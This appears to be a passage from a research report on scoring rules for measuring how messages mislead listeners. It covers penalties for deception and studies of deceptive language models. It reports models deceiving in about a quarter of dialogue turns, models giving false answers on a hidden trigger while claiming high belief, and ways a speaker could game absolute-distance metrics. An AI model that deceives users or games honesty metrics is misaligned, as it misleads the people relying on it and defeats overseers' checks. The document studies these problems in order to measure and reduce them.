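One could similarly try to define a misleading message by its worst effect on any decision with payoffs between $0 and $1. Suppose the ball in the shell game is under the first cup, and you must choose between two tickets. The first pays 99 cents if the ball is under the first or third cup, and the second pays $1 if it's under the second cup. Before you look under the third cup, the first ticket is worth 66 cents to you and the second is worth 33 cents, so you take the first. After you find that cup empty, the first is worth 49.5 cents and the second is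 worth 50 cents, so you take the second and lose 99 cents. A lie that the ball is under the second cup could cost you at most $1. By this measure, then, seeing that the third cup is empty is about as misleading as being told the lie.

One could also compare the most the receiver could lose before the message with the most she could lose after it. When the truth is known, a receiver whose credence in it is q can lose up to $1 if q is at most 1/2, and up to (1 − q)/q dollars if q is higher. A message that takes her from 0.5 to 0.2 leaves that maximum at $1, so by this measure the car seller didn't mislead the buyer, even though the gearbox was failing. A worst case is useful for guaranteeing that forecasts will serve everyone reasonably well, but it is too crude to measure the effect of a particular message.

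### Comparing and training AI systems

The best measure of AI honesty depends on whether the goal is to compare systems, train a system or set penalties. When systems are compared after the facts are known, it matters most that the measure fits the users' stakes. The earlier example of safe tap water shows why. Speaker X lowered everyone's credence that the water was safe from 0.8 to 0.6, while Speaker Y lowered it to 0.001 for five people in a hundred.

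If people stop drinking the water when their confidence that it is safe falls below some threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, X changes everyone's behaviour and Y changes that of only five people. At thresholds between 0.001 and 0.6, only Y does any harm. Someone who drinks tap water only when she is at least 95% sure it is safe was already buying bottled water, so neither speaker harms her. For yes-or-no questions, a judge can plot the average loss that each system causes at every threshold. If one system causes less loss at every threshold, it scores better under every strictly proper scoring rule, and the judge doesn't have to choose a rule.

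Locality matters in comparisons because, when a question has too many possible answers to list, a judge may be able to measure only the listener's credence in the right one. The logarithmic score depends only on that credence. Strict propriety matters less than it does in training, provided that nobody adjusts the systems to do well on the comparison. Comparisons with the truth can't separate dishonesty from error, since a sincerely mistaken system can leave its users with the same beliefs as a lying one would.

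In training, strict propriety matters most, because training will reinforce exaggeration if the measure rewards it, as absolute distance does. Boundedness comes second, because without it a few users with tiny credences in the truth could dominate the training signal. Some scores are both strictly proper and bounded.

Strict propriety doesn't fully settle the choice of measure either, because a system can rarely bring a user to exactly its own credence. If its credence is 0.8 and the only two sentences available would leave the user at 0.62 or 0.95, the Brier score favours 0.95 and the logarithmic score favours 0.62, as in the earlier example. When users act mainly on high credence thresholds, as they do in questions of safety, overshooting to 0.95 is the more serious error, so the logarithmic score fits better.

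### Penalties for deception

Someone who sets penalties has to consider how speakers and listeners will respond to them. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, model a sender who wants a receiver to have a high estimate of some quantity θ, such as the value of a firm. The sender has a private signal s about it. The official language would have him report s + x, where x is a discrepancy between the language and what he knows. On a résumé, for instance, s might be a candidate's ability and s + x the credentials that are supposed to reflect it. If he reports r, his payoff is

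P − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P − m)²

where P is the receiver's expectation of θ after the report and m is his own. The second term is the cost of lying, which depends on how far the report departs from what the language prescribes. The third is the cost of deception, which is the squared gap between the two expectations. The receiver knows all this and interprets the report rationally. All the random quantities are normally distributed, and Bertomeu and Cheynel look for equilibria in which the report and the receiver's response are linear.

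The table applies their formulas to a case where θ and x both have variance 1, x averages 0 and the sender knows θ exactly.

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Variance the receiver is left with | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.053 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.276 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 4 | below 0.001 | 99.8 |

Without a deception cost, the sender passes the whole discrepancy x to the receiver, who can't separate it from s. A deception cost makes him filter most of it out. He also exaggerates more, because she now responds more strongly to what he says, but she can predict the average exaggeration and subtract it. A higher lying cost has the opposite effects. As c approaches 0, the receiver can learn everything the sender knows from his report, and the exaggeration grows without limit. But when c is exactly 0, the only linear equilibrium conveys no information.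 The sender would always want her expectation to be 1/e above his own, she would always discount for that, and there is no cost of inflating the report to stop the process.

Some of this would hold for any strictly proper score. A rational receiver corrects for predictable exaggeration, so it doesn't distort her beliefs under any of these scores. If her regret is measured against the sender's credences, its expected value equals the accuracy she could expect to gain by learning what he knows. Penalizing the sender for that regret therefore gives him a reason to be informative.

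Other results depend on the penalty being the squared gap. If the penalty is e times forward KL, the sender still faces the squared gap, but it is multiplied by e divided by the receiver's remaining variance. This penalizes a given error more when the receiver expects precise reports, which makes the sender's reports more precise. As long as the sender is somewhat uncertain, the report still becomes fully revealing when e is very large or c is very small. For intermediate values, there can be several equilibria. With c = 1, e = 0.25, variance 1 for θ and x, and variance 0.01 for the error in the sender's signal, there are three, whereas the squared gap always gives exactly one in which a higher report raises the receiver's expectation. A regulator who raised the KL penalty therefore couldn't be sure which equilibrium would follow.

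An absolute gap would change the sender's incentives more. With a squared gap, a small first distortion adds almost nothing to the penalty, so a sender who takes the receiver's response as fixed always has some reason to overstate. With a penalty of e|P − m|, each unit of overstatement adds e to the penalty and gains him 1. If e is above 1, he has no reason to push the receiver's expectation beyond his own, and if e is below 1, the penalty never outweighs the gain.

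The measure also depends only on expected values. Suppose a seller knows that a product has a 1% chance of costing its buyer $10,000, and he convinces her that it will certainly cost her $100. Both expect a cost of $100, so by this measure he hasn't deceived her. This can't happen in the model, because everything is normally distributed, but a regulator who copied the formula would miss the deception. A Brier or logarithmic score over the possible costs would detect it.

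Bertomeu and Cheynel then add a term that makes an untrue report cost less when it doesn't deceive. The term is k/2 times the lie, r − s − x, times the gap, P − m. When k is close to 2√(ce) and e is very large, the report is almost fully revealing and the penalties cost the sender almost nothing on average. This result depends on the squares too. At k = 2√(ce) the whole penalty is

½[√c (r − s − x) + √e (P − m)]²

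which is 0 whenever an upward lie comes with a downward error of the right size in the receiver's expectation. The sender can cancel one against the other. A penalty based on the absolute sizes of the lie and the error wouldn't allow this, and it's hard to see why a court should.

Strict propriety lets a regulator enforce a deception cost without knowing the sender's private expectation, m, which may be especially hard to find out for an AI system. The sender's expected value of (P − θ)² is (P − m)² plus the variance of θ under his beliefs, which his report can't change. A regulator who later observes θ can therefore charge for (P − θ)² and create the same incentives as charging for (P − m)². The outcome can also replace the sender's beliefs in the regret of any other strictly proper score, so strict propriety is as important for penalties as for training.

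Boundedness also matters, because nobody can pay an infinite fine. Shuford and colleagues raised the same problem with logarithmic scoring of exams, asking "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?" How well the measure fits the receiver's stakes matters most when the aim is compensation. Bertomeu and Cheynel note that under US securities law, the regulator can penalize a material misstatement without showing that any investor relied on it, while damages at trial usually require proof that the deception caused a loss. Such damages depend on the decision the investor actually made, so the court doesn't need to average over the decisions she might have faced.

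## Measurements on forecasters and language models

Scoring the same forecasts by several rules and comparing the rankings shows how much the choice of rule matters in practice. Over five years, 1,030 Stanford students took 15-question tests in which they gave probabilities for the answers. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, ranked the students by their total quadratic (Brier), spherical and logarithmic scores.

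| Scores compared | Average rank correlation | Pairs of students who change order |
|---|---|---|
| Brier and logarithmic | 0.979 | about 6% |
| Spherical and logarithmic | 0.968 | about 8% |
| Brier and spherical | 0.994 | about 3% |

The last column is an estimate that treats the correlations as Spearman coefficients and assumes the totals are roughly normally distributed. By this estimate, about 1,200 of the 19,900 pairs of students in a class of 200 would reverse order if the teacher switched from the Brier to the logarithmic score.

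Totals hide some of the disagreement, because differences on one question can cancel differences on another. Suppose one student answers a question with the credences the doctor had before she heard about Mozambique, and another answers it with the credences she had afterwards. The first student ranks higher on the logarithmic score, and the second ranks higher on the other two.

Bickel concludes that the Brier and spherical scores "perform poorly" on rank order compared with the logarithmic score. If students should be ranked by their credence in the correct answer, the logarithmic score always ranks them correctly on a single question, because it depends only on that credence. But supporters of the Brier score dispute that the other credences should be ignored. The exam results show that the choice of score can affect grades, but they don't establish which grades are fair.

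Bickel also looked at students who don't simply maximize their expected score. A risk-averse student may do best by reporting credences he doesn't hold, even if the score is strictly proper. Suppose his dissatisfaction grows exponentially with his logarithmic penalty, so that it equals 1 divided by his reported credence in the right answer. If his real credence is 0.8, he should report 2/3. Bickel found that in many situations such attitudes distort reports least under the logarithmic score. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, replies that this depends on the utility function Bickel chose. The problem needn't arise for a language model trained to maximize its average reward, but clipping large penalties during training would reintroduce it.

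### Exaggerating and hedging by the same amount

Machete thinks Bickel showed that the rankings differ but didn't explain why. Machete's own explanation starts with forecasts that are wrong by a fixed amount. If an event has a probability of 0.7, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are both wrong by 0.2, but the first is too uncertain and the second is too confident.

| Forecast | Brier regret | Logarithmic regret | Spherical regret |
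|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| 0.9 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.033 |

When two forecasts for a yes-or-no question are equally far from the true probability, one above it and one below, the logarithmic score favours the more uncertain forecast, the spherical score favours the more confident one, and the Brier score rates them equally. Machete proves that this holds whenever the true probability isn't 0.5 and both forecasts are strictly between 0 and 1.

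Schervish's theorem explains this. The regret of 0.9 comes from decision thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and the regret of 0.5 from thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. The logarithmic score puts more weight on the first range, the spherical score puts more on the second, and the Brier score weights them equally.

The preference can outweigh a difference in error size. On the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0.5 is about as bad as one of 0.858, so a forecast of 0.87 is worse than one of 0.5 even though it is closer to 0.7.

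Machete therefore recommends the spherical score for forecasts of extreme inflation, where overstating the risk might set off panic buying, and the logarithmic score for forecasts of drought, where understating the risk might lead water companies to waste water. If the chance of drought is 0.1, the logarithmic regret is 0.084 for a forecast of 0.02 and 0.025 for a forecast of 0.18. The forecast of 0.02 is slightly better under the spherical score.

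The advice works only for rare events. In a dry year when the chance of drought is 0.6, the logarithmic score favours a forecast of 0.5 over one of 0.7, even though Machete wants to avoid understating the risk. Someone who knows that understating a risk does more harm than overstating it could use an asymmetric score, such as one from the beta family with unequal parameters.

The result also depends on how the size of an error is measured. Machete uses the difference between the credences, and the Brier regret is twice the square of that difference, so the Brier score is bound to be neutral by this measure. Suppose instead that one forecaster multiplies the true odds by 4 and the other divides them by 4. If the true probability is 0.7, their forecasts are about 0.90 and 0.37. The logarithmic regrets are 0.161 and 0.226, so the logarithmic score favours the confident forecaster.

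Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, compares two forecasts of a continuous quantity whose true distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Both forecasts have the right centre, but one has a standard deviation of σ, which is greater than 1, and the other has a standard deviation of 1/σ. The wider forecast does better under the logarithmic score and the continuous version of the Brier score, and the two tie under the spherical score. If σ is 2, the logarithmic regret is 0.32 for the wide forecast and 0.81 for the narrow one. Du warns against concluding that wide or narrow forecasts do better in general under any of these scores.

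Du recommends always including the logarithmic score, partly because each alternative he considers can rate a forecast below another that gave the actual outcome a lower probability, no matter how many times lower. The same can happen when a message changes someone's credences. Suppose a librarian looking for a misplaced book has credence 0.01 in each of 100 shelves. A colleague's remark raises her credence in the right shelf to 0.1 and her credence in one wrong shelf to 0.9. Her logarithmic score improves from 4.61 to 2.30, but her Brier score worsens from 0.99 to 1.62.

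Whether the remark helped her depends on what she does next. If she searches the shelves in order of credence, she will find the book on the second attempt instead of needing about 50 attempts on average. If she has time to check only one shelf, she has lost her 1% chance of finding the book. Du's objection is persuasive only in the first situation.

### Earthquakes and football matches

The scores can differ greatly when probabilities are small. Serafini and colleagues treated a five-year earthquake forecast for 8,993 areas of Italy as the truth, then multiplied all its probabilities by various constants and compared the resulting forecasts. The Brier score favours a forecast that is 1,000 times too low over one that is 4 times too high, and the logarithmic score does the reverse. For small probabilities, the Brier regret of the high forecast is about nine times that of the low one, while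 the logarithmic regret of the low forecast is about 3.7 times that of the high one. By the Brier score, an official who persuades the public that there is practically no danger would therefore do less damage than one who persuades them that the danger is four times what it is.

Serafini and colleagues also asked how often each score would favor a correct forecast over a rival that gave one third of the true probability. They considered 10,000 areas, each with a true probability of 0.001, and counted a score as favoring a forecast only if a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. The logarithmic score favored the correct forecast 30.3% of the time and the Brier score 20.8%. Both almost never favored the wrong one, and most comparisons were inconclusive.

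This apparently large gap comes from a difference of one earthquake. The logarithmic score ranks the correct forecast higher once at least 12 areas have had an earthquake, and the Brier score does so at 13. When the lower forecast was correct, both scores ranked it higher about 15% of the time. With half as many areas, the two scores did equally well throughout.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, ran a larger test of the same kind. He converted bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches into probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. To simulate each match, he took one of these sets as the truth and drew a result from it. A perfect forecaster gave the true probabilities, and an imperfect one gave those of another match with similar odds. He then checked how often each scoring rule gave the perfect forecaster the better average score over a series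 of matches.

The logarithmic score generally identified the perfect forecaster more often than the Brier score did. When the two forecasters were most alike, the Brier score did so more often than the ranked probability score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of "home win" and "home win or draw". The strictly proper measure for the student's grade was built the same way. Taking closeness to the truth into account made it harder to identify the perfect forecaster.

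In theory, the logarithmic score should be best at identifying the better forecaster. The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the full set of observed outcomes, so the forecaster with the better score gave those outcomes a higher probability. If one of the two has exactly the right probabilities, and each is equally likely to be that one, choosing the forecaster with the better logarithmic score gives the smallest possible chance of error, so no other score can do better on average.

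But this assumes that one forecaster is perfect. Wheatcroft acknowledges that real forecasters never are, and that the choice of score then depends on which imperfect forecasts one prefers, a question he leaves open. His results make a good case for using the logarithmic score to find a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right, but a weaker case for using it to compare two forecasters who are both somewhat wrong.

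### What carries over to messages

A listener's credences after a message can be scored like a forecast, so Machete's result applies to exaggeration. Suppose a speaker has credence 0.7 in a claim and raises a listener's credence from 0.5 to 0.9. By the figures above, the speaker misled her on the logarithmic score, informed her on the spherical score, and did neither on the Brier score.

The high correlations between exam rankings are less relevant, because students differ widely in what they know and any sensible score will rank a very good student above a very bad one. A message may change a listener's credences only slightly, so judging it is more like ranking two nearly equal students.

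The Brier and logarithmic scores can disagree about whether a very small change in credences moves a listener closer to the truth, and we can calculate how often. Suppose there are three states, we know which is true, and the listener's credences move a tiny distance in a random direction. If she divides her credence in the false states equally between them, the scores almost never disagree. They disagree more often as that credence becomes more concentrated, approaching one case in six when nearly all of it is on one state. As the number of states grows, this limit approaches one in four. Real messages don't move people in random directions, so these figures show only that disagreement needn't be rare.

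The logarithmic score's advantage in finding the better forecaster doesn't apply when a judge knows both the truth and what the listener believed. Wheatcroft needs many matches because one result can't reveal the true probabilities. Someone who wants to know whether a remark left a car buyer further from the truth about her gearbox needs to know only the state of the gearbox and the buyer's credences. The advantage does apply if the judge wants to measure the listener against the true probabilities but knows only the outcomes.

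A speaker also has less control over the credences being scored than a forecaster, who chooses the number himself. The listener's credences depend on how she interprets the speaker's words and on what she believed before. Results about what an honest forecaster should report therefore apply to a speaker only as far as he can predict his listener's response.

### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measured deception in language models by its effect on a listener's beliefs. In each dialogue, one model had private information and a goal, and another played a listener with no reason to suspect deception. There were four tasks:

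- A seller tries to persuade a buyer to come to a house showing.
- A nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to live more healthily.
- A charity worker asks for a donation.
- Two negotiators divide a set of items.

The facts in each task are a list of true-or-false features, such as whether the house has a garage. A language model estimates the listener's credence in each feature from the dialogue so far. "Belief misalignment" is the change in the total absolute gap between these credences and the facts from the start of the dialogue to the end, divided by the number of statements the speaker made. It is positive if the dialogue left the listener further from the truth. Apart from the division, this is the definition of misleadingness used in this report, with absolute distance as the score.

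Abdulhai and colleagues compared it with four other metrics by calculating how closely each matched the ratings of 20 annotators. The annotators rated 60 dialogues, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive).

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Change in the listener's distance from the facts | 0.788 |
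| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs moved, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of statements that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of statements that a judge model calls false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | The judge model's rating of each statement from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

Both metrics based on the listener's beliefs matched the ratings better than those based on individual statements, which supports judging messages by their effects. It is less certain that belief misalignment matches the ratings better than deceptive regret does. If the 60 dialogues are an independent sample, the 95% interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. A paired test could be more decisive because both metrics used the same dialogues.

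Deceptive regret, which isn't regret in the sense used for scoring rules, did surprisingly well. Like Skyrms's measure of the amount of information in a signal, it has no benchmark, so it rises as much when a speaker informs a listener as when he misleads her. Its correlation may be high because large changes in belief in these dialogues were usually away from the truth, or because people find persuasive speakers deceptive.

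None of the five metrics is a Brier or logarithmic version of belief misalignment, so the correlations can't show which score best matches human judgment. Both versions would be easy to calculate by replacing each absolute gap with its square or with minus the logarithm of the credence in the fact. If a listener starts at 0.5 on every feature, and the speaker makes her certain of the truth about some and of a falsehood about others, one truth makes up for one falsehood under absolute distance. Under squared distance it takes three truths, and under the logarithmic score no number is enough. Annotators could rate dialogues with different mixtures of truths and falsehoods to test which score best matches their judgments.

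### When absolute distance is safe

Absolute distance isn't strictly proper, because it can reward a speaker for leaving a listener more confident than the speaker is. This doesn't matter in these tasks as long as the speaker knows the facts. For example, the house seller has a list of the true features, so he minimizes belief misalignment by making the buyer certain of every fact. Doing so would also give him the best result on any strictly proper score.

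For a single feature with a known answer, absolute distance and every strictly proper score also agree on whether the buyer moved closer to the truth, but they can disagree about a whole dialogue. Suppose a house has a garage and a damp basement, and the buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. The seller talks at length about the garage and describes the basement as cosy. The buyer's credence in the garage rises to 0.95, and her credence that the basement is damp falls to 0.10.

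| Score, added over both features | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Squared distance | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Logarithmic | 1.39 | 2.35 |
| Spherical | 0.59 | 0.89 |

By absolute distance, the seller informed her, because a gain of 0.45 on the garage outweighs a loss of 0.40 on the basement. The dialogue is misleading under all three strictly proper scores. Absolute distance therefore makes it too easy for a speaker to offset hiding one defect by being frank about other things.

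Dividing by the number of statements also lets a seller lower his belief misalignment by spreading the same deception over more statements. If he raises the buyer's total distance from the facts by 2 in four statements, his belief misalignment is 0.5. If he takes ten statements to raise it by the same amount, it is 0.2. This problem doesn't depend on the choice of score, and measuring the total change instead of the average would fix it.

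### Reducing belief misalignment

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3.1. Without being instructed to deceive, the models did so in about 26% of their turns. Newer models have since replaced them, so the results mainly show what the metric can detect.

Training models to follow instructions and satisfy human raters didn't reliably reduce belief misalignment, which is normalized here to run from 0 to 1. On the nutrition task, the smaller Llama model's score fell from 0.44 before this training to 0.13 after it. On the house task, where the goal was to persuade the buyer, the larger Llama model's score rose from 0.20 to 0.67.

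They then used the metric as a training signal on the house task, with 9,700 pairs of dialogues for training and 2,400 for testing. Proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave the best results.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
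| Llama 8B, trained to minimize belief misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The headline result is a 77.6% reduction, from 0.49 to 0.11, relative to the instruction-tuned model. Relative to the actual starting model, the reduction is 74%. Both percentages depend on how the metric is normalized, because its raw values can be negative and setting a different raw value to 0 would change the percentages.

Abdulhai and colleagues say that the training didn't significantly reduce task performance, though the average task reward fell by about a quarter. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues lowered the metric less, but with no loss of reward. The trained model did well on the same metric it had been rewarded for lowering. This shows that a language model can learn to lower the metric, but not that the buyer would be better off by a different score.

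The metric isn't strictly proper, and this would matter more in ordinary use, where a model is often unsure. A real nutritionist doesn't have a list of each food's true effects on each patient. If a model were only 60% confident that a diet would help, training on the metric would reward it for making the patient certain that it would.

### Training on readers' forecasts

In an older project, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using a strictly proper score. They trained a model to write paragraphs that help readers make good forecasts. They call a model linguistically calibrated if readers who rely on its text make calibrated forecasts. For example, answers to which readers give a probability of 40% should be right 40% of the time.

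The method has two stages. In the first, the original model writes many answers to the same request, and another model summarizes them in one paragraph. The confidence expressed in each claim depends on how often it appeared in the answers. If 90% of the answers attribute a song to one group and 5% to another, the summary describes the first group as very likely and the second as possible. Band and colleagues then fine-tune the original model on these summaries.

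In the second stage, the model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to give probabilities for the answers to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the right answer. Because this scoring rule is strictly proper, the expected reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true ones.

This reward depends only on the reader's credences after reading, whereas misleadingness also subtracts her score from before reading. The model can't change that earlier score, so the amount subtracted is the same for every paragraph it might write about a given question. Training against misleadingness on the logarithmic score would therefore give the model the same incentives as this reward.

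The logarithmic score also suits open questions, because it requires only the reader's credence in the right answer.

Calibration alone would be too weak a goal. If each of two answers is right half the time, a reader who always assigns each a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, even if she learned nothing from the text. The logarithmic reward is also higher for paragraphs that move readers towards the right answer.

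Band and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards. In evaluations by people and language models, the resulting model's text was significantly better calibrated than text from models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement extended to scientific and biomedical questions, and to biographies, a task left out of the training.

### Brier, logarithmic and spherical rewards for confidence

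Band and colleagues used the logarithmic score as a reward, while Ye and colleagues mainly used the Brier score. Both scores are strictly proper, but the choice between them matters when the model can't express its confidence exactly.

Suppose a model can say only "probably" or "certainly", and readers take these words to mean credences of 0.6 and 0.99. Each scoring rule implies a confidence level at which the model should switch from "probably" to "certainly".

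| Reward based on | Says "certainly" when its credence is above |
|---|---|
| Absolute distance | 0.50 |
| Spherical score | 0.76 |
| Brier score | 0.80 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.88 |

A model trained on absolute distance would output "certainly" whenever its credence in a claim was above 0.5. The threshold is higher under all three strictly proper scores, but it varies considerably among them. At a credence of 0.85, a model trained on the Brier score would output "certainly" and one trained on the logarithmic score would output "probably".

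The scores also differ in how strongly they correct overconfidence. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. Its expected regret under the Brier score is nearly the same whether it says "certainly" (0.072) or "probably" (0.080). Under the logarithmic score, its expected regret is 0.429 for "certainly" and 0.092 for "probably". A developer mainly concerned about overconfident answers therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, as long as the occasional very large penalties don't make training unstable.

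Confident wording seems to affect what people do. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), Asad, Obadinma and colleagues asked language models to rate how likely their answers were to be correct and, separately, how firmly they could defend them. When annotators compared two deceptive answers, they said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher defence rating. The study measured what people expected to do and didn't measure changes in their credences, but it suggests that overclaiming can make a false answer more harmful.

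The same experiments bear on whether a judge can use the speaker's credences as the benchmark when the speaker is a language model. The models often admitted that their deceptive answers were unlikely to be correct, while claiming they could defend them. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, low reported belief identified deception with a score of up to 0.99 when the models had been told to give false answers, and up to 0.89 when they deceived without that instruction.

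But some models reported high belief in the false answers they had been trained to give in response to a hidden trigger. If a judge used those reports as the benchmark, a listener who came to believe the falsehood would appear to have moved closer to the speaker's belief, and every strictly proper score could count the lie as informative.
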